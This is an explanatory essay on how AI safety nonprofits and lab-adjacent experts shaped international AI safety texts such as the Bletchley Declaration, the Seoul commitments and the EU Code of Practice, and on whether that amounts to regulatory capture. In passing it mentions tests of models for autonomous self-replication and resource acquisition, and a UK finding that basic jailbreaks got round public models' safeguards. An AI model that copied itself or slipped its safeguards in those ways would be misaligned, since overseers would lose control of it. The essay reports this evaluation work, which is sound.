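# AI safety nonprofits and lab-adjacent experts as co-authors of international AI safety texts

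## The people, the organisations and the texts

International AI safety texts are declarations, company pledges, scientific reports and codes. Since 2023, governments and AI developers have used them to set out what could go wrong with the most capable AI systems and what the firms building them should do about it. The texts concern general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, like those behind ChatGPT. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and a few other firms develop the most capable of these models. People in the field call these firms labs or AI companies.

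Governments agreed some of the texts among themselves and left others to outside specialists. Many of those specialists worked outside the AI companies but had once been employed there, had tested their models, or shared funders and close professional ties with their staff. "Lab-adjacent" describes that connection and implies no fault. The dispute is over how these specialists' involvement affected the wording.

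### The texts

| Date | Text | Who formally issued it | Who held the pen | Does it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Not public | No |
| 21 May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | The UK and South Korean governments, announcing pledges by 16 companies | Not public | No; the pledges are voluntary |
| September 2024 | *Governing AI for Humanity* | The UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI | The body's members, with UN staff | No; it contains recommendations |
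| January 2025 | International AI Safety Report, first edition | The UK government, as publisher | Yoshua Bengio as chair, with a team of independent writers | No; it recommends no policies |
| 10 July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code) | The European Commission, as publisher | 13 independent experts | Signing is voluntary, but the law behind it binds |
| February 2026 | International AI Safety Report, second edition | The UK government, as publisher | Bengio as chair, with over 30 writers | No; it recommends no policies |

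The Bletchley Declaration came out of the first AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gives the full text and lists the participants, including China and the United States, but does not name a drafter. The governments affirmed that companies building unusually powerful systems have a particularly strong responsibility for safety. They named testing as one way to meet that responsibility but set no deadline or penalty.

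Six months later, the companies went further in the Seoul commitments. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In the framework, the company would define the point at which a model's risks become intolerable and, in the extreme, commit not to develop or deploy a model whose risks it could not bring below that point. The signatories included Amazon, Meta and the Chinese firm Zhipu as well as the best-known labs.

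It is unclear who drafted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the sources differ. The Blavatnik School of Government's staff biography *Rebecca Anselmetti* lists them among the work of a British official, so civil servants had some part in them. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public database of AI policy documents, classifies the same text as a proposal from a private company. Both could be right, since companies usually see the pledges they are asked to sign before anyone announces them.

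The authorship of the Safety Report is much better documented. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) credits 96 experts by name and role. The writers "collectively had full discretion over its content". Britain's AI Safety Institute, a government body, shared the secretariat with Mila, the Montréal institute that Bengio founded. The UK government also commissioned the second edition, according to the chair's office of the International AI Safety Report (2026). Funding a report does not amount to controlling its text, but the British government was closely involved throughout.

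The EU Code has the most legal weight. The EU's AI Act, which is binding law, places duties on all providers of general-purpose models and extra duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", the Act's term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. The Code describes one way of meeting those duties. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), 13 independent experts developed it with input from more than 1,000 stakeholders. The experts were unpaid, and their wording now shapes how large firms answer to a regulator. Companies that sign can show compliance by following the Code, with less paperwork and more certainty than those that don't sign and must show it by other means. The list of signatories in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and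 OpenAI but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

### Why governments went outside

In June 2023 Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one researcher who specialised in frontier AI, the most advanced models, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). The government had just set up the taskforce to examine such models, and it later became the AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). The researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had three years' experience and had paused a doctorate to take the job. Rajkumar later became a vice-chair of the EU Code (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, *Nitarshan Rajkumar*).

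Ian Hogarth, who chaired the Taskforce, said these researchers were among the hardest people in the world to hire because so much money and attention had gone into AI. Officials could also study the companies' models closely only if the companies granted access. When Hogarth reported in September, the Bletchley summit was eight weeks away. The Taskforce therefore recruited from universities, nonprofits and companies, and signed up outside organisations as partners. Hogarth warned that without neutral testers, AI companies would be "marking their own homework".

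Hogarth gave this figure while advertising for recruits, so he had good reason to make the gap look wide. It covers only one department, leaving out the security and data-policy specialists whom the British state already employed, as well as the US government and the EU. Still, a single researcher could not have checked several companies' accounts of their own models. The department then hired fast. By September 2023, after 11 weeks, Hogarth counted more than 50 years of combined frontier AI experience on the team, up from three at the start. A ministerial answer given while the Taskforce existed, in Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*, put the number of researchers at 14.

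### Who the experts were

METR, an evaluation nonprofit in Berkeley, California, tests AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. It was called ARC Evals until late 2023. Before partnering with the Taskforce, it worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on pre-release tests of "autonomous replication and adaptation", which is roughly a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and keep running without human help.

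Governance research groups study rules and institutions more than models. One British and American example, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), had 30 full-time staff at the end of 2024. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) says that it lent staff to the British technology department and the AI Security Institute that year, supported the International AI Safety Report, and gave AI companies feedback on their safety frameworks. Its director of policy and research, Markus Anderljung, became a vice-chair of the EU Code. The annual report is partly an appeal to donors, so GovAI had no reason to understate its influence, but the posts and secondments are matters of fact.

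The best-known contributor is Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models. He sat on the Taskforce's advisory board in 2023 and has chaired both editions of the Safety Report.

Some people left AI companies and then worked for governments or advised them. Paul Christiano had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to do what people intend, and joined the same advisory board as Bengio. Christiano had also co-founded the Alignment Research Center, the organisation from which METR grew. Counting nonprofit experts, former company staff and government advisers as separate voices therefore means counting Christiano three times.

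### Five ways of taking part

Involvement in a text can mean several things, and they carry very different amounts of control over the wording.

A chair runs the process and often answers for the result. Bengio had ultimate responsibility for the Safety Report even though others wrote most of it. Drafters write or edit the text, as Sam Manning of GovAI and Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI did in the writing groups of both editions of the report. For the EU Code, the chairs and vice-chairs of the working groups also wrote the drafts.

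An adviser has an appointed role but does not write the text. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to the expert panel for the second Safety Report, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel "provided technical feedback only".

A nonprofit can also supply the template for an international text, which is harder to see because it need not take part in the drafting. In the talk *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* (2025), METR's policy director, Painter, explained that METR first formulated the idea behind the companies' safety frameworks in early 2023, with advice from Christiano and others. The idea was that a company would say in advance which dangerous abilities it was not ready to handle, and what it would do if a model showed them. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024),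 three companies had already published detailed policies by the time of the Seoul summit. Sixteen companies made a pledge there that contains a very similar set of ideas but does not name METR.

Commenting on a draft is the weakest form of participation, because the drafters may ignore the remarks they receive. Most of the 1,000 or more participants in the EU Code were commenters.

The Safety Report's reviewer lists do not show whether OpenAI influenced the text. The company was not among the 14 industry reviewers of the 2025 edition but was among the 18 of the 2026 edition. The 2026 edition also narrowed the scope to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI and dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental harm, all of which the first edition had covered. The lists are not enough to connect the two changes, because the civil society reviewers also grew, from 19 organisations to 30, and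 by the same logic their growing numbers should have kept bias and privacy in. (The "civil society" label is loose, as the 30 include NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry.) The 2026 edition attributes the narrower scope to "extensive consultation" and to a wish to complement a new UN scientific panel. Bengio and colleagues considered reviewers' feedback and adopted it "where appropriate". Determining what OpenAI changed, if anything, would require the company's comments and the drafts from before and after them.

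### Capture and epistemic communities

Critics and defenders of the experts tend to draw on two ideas from social science. One is regulatory capture, in which rules come to serve the regulated industry rather than the public. This can happen without bribery or even bad faith, because regulators who depend on an industry for information, staff and future jobs can come to see problems as the industry does.

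The other idea is the epistemic community. Haas (1992), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a special issue of the journal *International Organization*, defined it as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a field and an authoritative claim to knowledge that matters for policy in it. The members may come from different disciplines, but they have four things in common:

- principles that give them a reason to act
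- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would work on it
- standards for judging what counts as good evidence
- a shared policy project, presumably out of a conviction that it will make people better off.

Haas had in mind cases such as the protection of the ozone layer, where governments do not understand the causes of a problem and turn to specialists. The specialists supply an informed interpretation, shaped partly by their wider outlook. If members of the community then take up posts in ministries and international secretariats, their way of seeing the problem becomes part of how those institutions work. In Haas's view, how far states follow the experts still depends heavily on the distribution of power among states.

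The British case in 2023 fits the first steps closely, but the Safety Report fits less well. Its first writing group included Sayash Kapoor, a Princeton researcher known for scepticism about claims of AI catastrophe, and Deborah Raji, who studies audits of AI systems and the harm these systems do to people now. The contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major". A community in Haas's sense may have made up only part of that group.

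Capture is about whom the rules benefit, while an epistemic community is about what the authors believe. To demonstrate capture, one has to show that the wording favoured the companies at the public's expense. An author's work at a company is a reason to look for capture but does not prove it. Capture is also possible when experts are sincere, because their honest beliefs may suit the companies, particularly if the companies hire and consult people who hold those beliefs.

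### Three views of the experts' role

One view is that the experts limited company influence by giving governments people who could question what a company said about its own models. Another is that they gave companies a further route into the texts, because people with company ties could put forward company-friendly ideas under an independent name. A third is that they displaced rights-focused civil society organisations, which work on discrimination, privacy, labour and free expression, and pushed the harms AI already causes down the agenda.

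Whether the experts acted as a check on the companies or served them depends on facts that can partly be looked up: whether the people who staffed the UK Taskforce influenced the Bletchley texts, how far authors shared employers and funders with the companies, who gained when clauses of the EU Code changed between drafts, and whether evaluators wrote in a need for their own services. Declarations of interests, the signed statements of jobs, money and ties that could bias a drafter, would help answer some of these questions, but they wouldn't show whether a declared tie affected the text.

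Whether the experts crowded out rights groups depends on who took part in the drafting, which harms companies must now assess, and whether a body chosen in a different way, like the UN's, wrote something different. The answers may support different conclusions. A code could be strict with companies about biological weapons and leave out discrimination almost entirely. In that case, those who credit the experts with standing up to industry and those who blame them for crowding out rights groups would both be right.

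## The case that independent experts limited company influence

The first view comes mostly from people who took part: the chair of the UK Taskforce, the EU Code's drafters and their colleagues at AI safety organisations. None of them set it out formally, but their statements together form an argument.

1. Few people understand frontier models well enough to judge the risks. This assumes that a drafter needs knowledge of the models more than, say, knowledge of discrimination law or of how audits go wrong.
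2. A government without such people has to rely on what the companies tell it. This assumes that officials can't learn or hire fast enough, and that the outsiders don't depend on the companies too.
3. Outsiders with technical standing can recognise weak wording and refuse it. This assumes that they want to, and that nobody above them can overrule them.
4. The texts therefore end up stricter than anything the companies would have written alone. This assumes some way of knowing what the companies would have written.

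### Who knew enough to write the texts

In *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos (2025), founder of the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, described ten months of intense drafting that produced four drafts and involved more than ten workshops with the companies that build the models. Nine experts ran the work on safety, and METR, the research organisation RAND and all the Western frontier companies took part. Campos called it "a highly expert-driven process" and thought this was key to its success, because few people know about frontier AI and even fewer know how to manage its risks.

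That is easy to accept for a question like how to test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon, but harder for the whole chapter. Campos also explained that the Code takes its basic risk-management steps from industries such as aviation, chemicals and nuclear power. Plenty of people outside AI know those industries well.

The British statements on governments' reliance on companies are the clearest. In his report for the Frontier AI Taskforce, Ian Hogarth quoted Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as saying in May 2023 that no one in government could get AI right. Hogarth replied that this could not be true if society was to cope with AI's progress, which is more a statement of intent than a rebuttal. In October, Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, repeated Hogarth's warning about companies marking their own homework (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech on AI*,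 2023).

Hogarth and Sunak were arguing for experts inside the state, which is different from letting nonprofits write the rules. Britain got its experts fairly quickly. By May 2024 the AI Safety Institute had more than 30 technical researchers, Hogarth wrote in the UK AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*. They had tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, worked. This is the best British evidence for the view, since people outside the companies checked the safeguards and published an unflattering result. But the speed of hiring also means that, at least in Britain, the shortage of expertise was a reason to bring in outsiders for only a year or so.

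Nine safety experts published a statement with the EU's final Code of Practice. They praised the staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the EU's AI rules, but warned that nobody there was assigned to track frontier AI development. They wanted the office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. The statement is available in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*.

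### Could they refuse?

The nine described themselves in that statement as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking". They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Bengio, leading drafter of EU code of practice for AI models*, reported in February that Bengio, one of the nine, was bracing for heavy pressure as the text neared completion and that he rejected some of the criticism of the draft at that time.

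Someone with Bengio's reputation can risk annoying a company. But the experts did not make the final decision, because the Commission had appointed them and would publish the result. It also needed companies to sign. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike* says the Commission was under pressure to show that the AI Act did not hold back innovation, and that signatures were the best way to show it. A week before publication, the Commission was still planning a workshop to win companies over, according to *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code* by CAIDP, a civil society group.

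The experts may have lost on whistleblower protection. Campos said it was in three of the four drafts and "died in the last draft", and guessed, without being certain, that a large company had pushed for the cut. In their statement, the nine asked the AI Office to set up a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers. They seem to have been asking for something they had wanted in the Code but could not keep there, although the EU already has a separate whistleblower law and the obstacle may have been legal. Either way, experts' willingness to refuse gave them less influence when the Commission needed the companies' agreement.

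### Is the result stricter than company policy?

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) thinks independent experts limited company influence. It judged that the safety chapter sets a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". Campos examined the chapter in more detail and found more mixed evidence.

| Subject | Company practice before the Code, according to Campos | What signatories must do |
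|---|---|---|
| Choice of risks | Each company picked its own | Cover four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; harmful manipulation |
| Size of the risk | Some labs probably estimated it privately; none published it | Estimate it, using ranges if they prefer |
| Theft of the model | Anthropic had just dropped insider threats from its standard | Protect against all thieves except states, including insiders |
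| Responsibility inside the company | OpenAI's policy covered much of this; few others did | Make an executive answerable for each risk and have a committee oversee them |
| Deciding when risk is too high | Companies already had thresholds, in varying detail | Much the same, but with no release if the risk is unacceptable |
| Safeguards on the model | Already common | Much the same |

Risk estimates are the strongest evidence in the table that the experts limited company influence. Campos thought that companies kept theirs private for public-relations reasons, so a group of companies seems unlikely to have volunteered this item. However, the central document that signatories must write, a "safety and security framework", is the companies' own frontier safety framework under another name, which several firms already used and the experts tightened.

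Campos is also a sympathetic source, having said that the Code improved on a risk-management framework that SaferAI had published. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a more systematic check, comparing the safety measures in the Code's third draft with what leading companies already did or had promised. Campos co-authored this paper too.

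In early 2025, a group of companies set out the changes they wanted to the second draft in a confidential paper, *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*. They wanted to decide for themselves how to divide responsibility for risk internally, and they wanted "large-scale discrimination" removed from the list of systemic risks. The final Code still has a whole commitment on internal responsibility, but large-scale discrimination is not one of its four compulsory risks. So the experts did not simply write what the companies asked for, though the companies' requests seem to have had some effect.

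### Why would companies attack their own agents?

The most persuasive evidence for this view is how much the companies complained. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology firms, attacked the second draft of the EU's GPAI Code on the day it came out. Its *EU's GPAI Code* (2024) objected that the drafters had revived ideas EU lawmakers had already rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment, and warned that the Code could become "an undemocratic vehicle" for overturning the legislative process. The association's policy project, the Disruptive Competition Project, made the same objection to the third draft in *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*. When the final version appeared, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) admitted that the safety measures were clearer but still called them disproportionate, giving external evaluations as its example.

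Companies also complained in private. A two-page briefing, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, describes the working groups as "led by members of civil society" and the draft as going far beyond the Act. Google Germany sent this briefing to the finance ministry in February 2025, according to an entry in Germany's official lobbying register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025). Eight days later it sent the ministry for digital affairs the companies' joint paper, in which they called the access that outside evaluators would get to their models a "red line".

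If the experts had been working for the companies, Google would have had little reason to bypass them and go to two German ministries, since asking the experts would have been simpler. This seems to me a strong argument, and anyone who calls the drafters industry agents has to answer it.

 It is weaker evidence against a subtler kind of influence.

Companies attack almost any draft that is still open to changes, because complaining takes little effort and may soften it. Not all outside observers read the second draft as harsh. In *Talks on the EU AI Act Code of Practice at a Crucial Phase*, the think tank CSIS found the draft "softer on industry" in places.

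Many of the complaints also had nothing to do with the nine safety experts. CCIA Europe's sharpest criticism of the final text was about copyright, which the other four experts handled along with transparency. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which was written by the people with the closest ties to AI labs.

A company can also fight the details of a text and still prefer it to the alternatives. Under the AI Act, the Commission could have imposed common rules if no adequate code had emerged. Most of the leading labs signed in the end, and Chatham House's *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) concludes that technology companies complain but mostly try to comply. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the AI Act through, said that the companies had won "important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version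 of general purpose AI code of practice*. Complaints about the second draft are therefore weak evidence of who was content with the final one.

The companies also have different interests. Meta refused to sign the code, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, complained of "over-reach". Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark has called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", in CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, though he was talking about government institutes, and a company can welcome those without accepting a legal duty. Some measures would plainly have hurt some kinds of firm more than others. The joint paper contains several objections on behalf of open models, which anyone can download and which their makers can't monitor afterwards. A code could anger Meta and the trade associations while suiting a lab that already did most of what the code required.

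The opposition makes it unlikely that the experts wrote what the companies told them to write, but they could still have shared an outlook with one or two labs and written rules those labs could accept.

### Campos on testers' bargaining power

Campos also said that outside testers have had "extremely little bargaining power" with AI companies, because a company can stop working with a tester who is too critical. Testers know this and don't ask for much. Campos expected the Code to partly fix this by making it easier for testers to share their concerns.

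The Code requires companies to send the AI Office a report on each model. Campos expected those reports to have room for outside testers' own findings, so the regulator would get the testers' opinion unfiltered even if the public did not. Campos added that company representatives had ranked the Code far above voluntary promises like the Seoul commitments. These are the impressions of someone who knows the field, but Campos offered no figures or named cases of testers whom companies had dropped. The talk took place in August 2025, when the duties had only just begun to apply. Campos expected visible effects by mid-2026 and doubted that the EU alone could make the most reluctant companies manage risk well.

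SaferAI has interests on both sides of this relationship. It advises both companies and governments, and it helped write the safety framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. It also grades companies' frameworks and works on risk modelling and risk estimation, where Campos hoped the Code would create demand for better methods. Campos still criticized companies in the same talk, suggesting that Anthropic had dropped insider threats from its security standard ten days before releasing a new model, partly because it wasn't ready to meet the standard.

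If Campos is right about the testers, that is a problem for the wider argument, which depends on outsiders who can say no to companies. By this account, the outsiders who knew the models best were afraid of losing access to them. Some drafters may have been much more independent than others. A professor with a secure post, like Bengio, was in a stronger position than someone whose organisation needed a lab's cooperation for its next project.

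### What the view predicts

If the experts limited company influence, most of the measures that companies fought hardest should have survived from draft to draft. Where such measures disappeared, there should be evidence that the Commission or its lawyers insisted on removing them. If the experts dropped such measures before anyone forced them to, that would count against the view.

If independent experts limited company influence, funding records should show that most drafters were free to displease the leading labs because their salaries, grants and likely next jobs did not depend on those labs or on people invested in them. Close ties to the labs would not refute this view by themselves, but they would if the drafters with the closest ties also produced the softest wording.

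If independent experts limited company influence, the final text should burden the labs closest to the drafters, not only Meta. Some early evidence supports this view. The nine experts wrote the safety chapter on the assumption that only 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it, so the burden would fall on the leading labs. But they also urged the Commission to keep the number that low, and the companies complained in their joint paper about how many models the rules would soon cover, so the two groups wanted much the same thing on that question.

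## The case that the experts gave companies a further route of influence

An expert can refuse a company's demands and still bring its ideas into a text. Like the first view of the experts' role, this one starts from a shortage of knowledge. Policymakers who know little about AI turn to people who know more, and *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a law paper, points out that the technology companies supplying the knowledge have interests of their own. Officials presumably realise this and give less weight to a proposal from OpenAI, but they may not be as wary of the same proposal from a nonprofit whose staff used to work there, or whose main donor has invested in a rival lab. Officials then hear the company's idea twice and may mistake the second hearing for independent confirmation.

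The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the Abu Dhabi company G42 among its industry reviewers and SaferAI, which helped write G42's safety framework, among its civil society reviewers. The lists don't show that the two had worked together, so a reader could easily miss the tie. There is no sign that SaferAI's comments served G42.

People who hold this view disagree about what connects the experts to the companies. Some point to money and careers. Others think experts and company staff learned to think alike, which could give companies influence even if nobody is biased by self-interest. Investors and advocates of open models complain instead that safety rules raise costs to a level only today's leading companies can afford.

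### Money and careers

The best-known evidence comes from Washington. In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, got most of its money from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It was close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and now treats an AI catastrophe as one of its main concerns.

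The salaries went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created. Three senators leading on AI legislation for Majority Leader Chuck Schumer each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted the government to license developers of advanced AI.

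Many interest groups pay for staff in Congress, but these fellows were controversial because their funder, Open Philanthropy, had links with the labs, which Bordelon set out. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Moskovitz joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. One of Open Philanthropy's senior programme officers sat on Anthropic's four-person board, and Open Philanthropy's former chief executive was married to Anthropic's president. RAND received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity, and that September RAND's chief executive joined the trust that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

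A researcher with ties like these may hesitate to offend a company in which the donor has a stake, or may hope to work there one day. Companies and donors can also pick people who already agree with them. A former congressional staffer told Wei, Ezell and colleagues, for their study of American AI policy, *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), that industry can support people whose sincere commitments "happen to line up with theirs".

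Some of the criticism came from inside the movement. In a forum thread, *Politico article on Open Phil Horizon Fellowship and EA*, one commenter cited Holly Elmore, who founded the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI. Elmore had written that many effective altruist institutions did not want to fund public campaigns for a pause in AI development, because they could lose influence by doing so. If that is right, some proposals are missing because nobody funds them, and declarations of interests would not reveal this bias.

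The funders and their grantees rejected the charge. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, told Bordelon that it took no active part in screening or placing fellows, that the OpenAI grant was for safety work and bought no shares, and that its officer on Anthropic's board had no financial interest in the company. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, denied selecting people for their beliefs about long-term risk. But according to a 2022 Open Philanthropy document that Bordelon found, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though the programme also valued ideological diversity. RAND and CSET said donors did not influence their conclusions. CSET's independence matters because its praise for the EU Code supports the first view and Open Philanthropy was its largest donor.

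Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, which is a good answer to the charge of personal greed. But organisations that depend on Moskovitz's grants could then receive more money if Anthropic does well, so the pledge shifts the conflict of interest to them rather than removing it.

The sums look large or small depending on the comparison. Matsakis (2023), in *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington*, reported that Open Philanthropy had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI, a total that covers far more than policy staff. It had set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first fellows. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, pointed out that five big technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022 alone. Matsakis also noted that some of the new think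 tanks wanted limits on the development of advanced models, which a company front would be unlikely to want.

The politics around the Politico story have since changed. In 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and several researchers whose employers took Open Philanthropy's money were all urging Congress to license AI developers. That agreement gave the story much of its force. By September 2025, according to the forum post *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* (2025), every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state AI laws. The criticism of Horizon continued nonetheless. More than half a dozen sceptical researchers told Politico's *DC vs. Silicon Valley* that the funded staff were skewing how policymakers discussed AI safety, and the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit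 placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* raised the subject again during Donald Trump's second term.

Bordelon reported mostly on Congress. The reporting shows that a philanthropic network with ties to labs paid people close to the drafting of American bills, but it doesn't show that the network changed any international text. The campaign group The Citizens has raised similar concerns about the UK Taskforce.

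### The same ideas, learned in the same places

A different form of the argument would remain even if Moskovitz had never invested in Anthropic. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a proposal for monitoring loss of control over AI, recommends philanthropic funding because it avoids dependence on the companies. It also warns that the philanthropists who fund AI safety are "not ideologically neutral" and that their assumptions could shape what a monitor looks for.

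The main scholarly work on those assumptions is *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, by Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (*First Monday*, 2024). They argued that a single epistemic community had formed from several overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism, the view that protecting humanity's long-term future should be a priority now. They examined how web forums and career advice, forecasts of AI progress, safety research, and prize competitions shape the community's members and ideas.

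Its opening example is a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads the book *Superintelligence*, spends time on the forums and takes a job building language models. A friend from the same group might join a nonprofit instead. Years later, both could comment on a draft code and agree about what counts as a serious risk, even though neither had lobbied the other.

This agreement could affect a text before anyone argues over its wording. A drafter who asks at what threshold a model becomes too dangerous to release has already assumed that a company will build it. Someone with a different background might ask whether the company should build it, or who compensates the people it harms.

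*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes the work by Ahmed and colleagues as an ethnography, a close study of a community's own practices. This method is good at showing how people and ideas move between companies, universities and policy organisations, but it can't show that any particular clause came from the community. Ahmed and colleagues also chose not to examine parallel groups in depth, such as the AI ethics researchers who concentrate on present harms. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the safety community is unusually close-knit or a normal academic field with its own journals, funders and jargon.

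Ahmed explained the origins of the study to Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. In 2022 the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field, and some of the money paid for computer science professors to take time off teaching. Some of the professors treated it as an ordinary grant and never looked into the donor's ideas. This shows how a movement can spread beyond its members, but taking the money did not make someone a believer. In a later interview, UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed added that philanthropic money also pays for journalism fellows in major newsrooms.

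The philosopher Émile Torres, who spent ten years in the movement before turning against it, made a stronger claim in the conversation with Hendrix. Torres said that DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety field all grew out of the same beliefs about superintelligence, and that the profit motive explains at most half of what the companies do.

If Torres is right, "capture" may be the wrong word. Wei and colleagues define it as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence on policymakers. Experts who got their ideas from the same books as the labs' founders were not necessarily influenced by industry. Their ideas could still be mistaken and could still suit the companies, but removing the companies from the process would not fix that.

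### Barriers that protect the leaders

Economists have long argued that established firms sometimes welcome strict rules because the rules keep out newcomers. Testing, security and paperwork cost much the same whether a developer has a hundred customers or a hundred million, so they burden small firms most. Duties to monitor a model after release are an even greater burden on the makers of open models.

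The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was among those who warned of regulatory capture in 2023. Wei and colleagues cite it as an example of a company whose accusations seem to serve its own interests, since an investor in start-ups may well prefer fewer rules. But people with nothing to gain have made the same point. Deborah Raji told Bordelon that only some companies could comply with a licensing regime, which would entrench existing monopolies. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, adds that professions threatened by AI, such as law and medicine, could also try to capture the regulator.

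Levine replied that rules aimed at frontier models would burden the richest companies but not start-ups. That depends on where the rules set the threshold. The drafters expected the EU Code's safety chapter to apply to 5 to 15 providers, which would leave out most small firms. But a start-up trying to catch up with the leaders would face the full set of duties just as it became a serious competitor. This problem is real, though narrower than the one investors describe.

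The labs disagreed on licensing. Altman supported it, but Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed it in June 2023 because it looked like "picking winners".

Wei and colleagues offer some evidence on how seriously outside experts took this danger. In January and February 2024 they held 17 interviews with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups, mostly American. They did not contact anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. Only three interviewees discussed companies using AI policy to affect competition, and two of those were doubtful. One said that keeping out rivals was not yet a goal because AI developers had not successfully commercialised their products. The other thought regulatory barriers were irrelevant when a training run costs a billion dollars. The first reason no longer holds, since the leading developers now have large businesses to protect.

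Most interviewees worried about weak rules or none. Interviewees named agenda-setting as a channel of company influence in 15 interviews, direct advocacy in 13 and influence over academics in 10. Most did not think American AI policy was already captured. Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as some scholars believe happened in finance. That counts somewhat against the argument from shared ideas, although seven interviewees worried that officials deferred to the status of technical experts and executives.

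The sample was small and not random, and the questions were about American policy and companies' own influence, not whether safety nonprofits pass on company ideas. This leading study of capture also came out of RAND, one of Open Philanthropy's larger grantees, where the first author was a fellow.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues looked beyond the United States in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026). They sorted company tactics into 27 types and found 249 instances in 100 news articles. Of these articles, 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of the Bletchley, Seoul and Paris summits, and 25 came from the researchers' own collection. Two people read each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, they had picked exactly the same tactics in only 21 articles and had none in common in 35, so the types evidently leave a lot to judgement. The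 researchers do not claim to measure how much capture occurs or whether it changed any rule.

The most common argument for light regulation in those articles was that rules stifle innovation, followed by complaints about red tape. Companies that secretly wanted strict rules to shut out rivals would have little reason to spread those arguments. Birhane and colleagues also mention a new political fund that campaigns for industry-friendly policy. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz, which had warned of regulatory capture, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, which would supposedly have benefited from that capture.

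None of the 27 types specifically covers safety nonprofits. The lab behind the study also takes foundation grants, including from MacArthur and Luminate. Anyone who dismisses the safety experts because of their funders would have to apply the same test to their critics.

### Does a shared vocabulary mean a shared interest?

Experts and companies both talk about frontier models, dangerous capabilities and thresholds, but this shared vocabulary doesn't show that the experts work for the companies. Doctors also talk about doses and side effects, as do drug companies they don't work for. If a nonprofit and a lab run the same test on the same model, they should get similar results and describe them in similar words.

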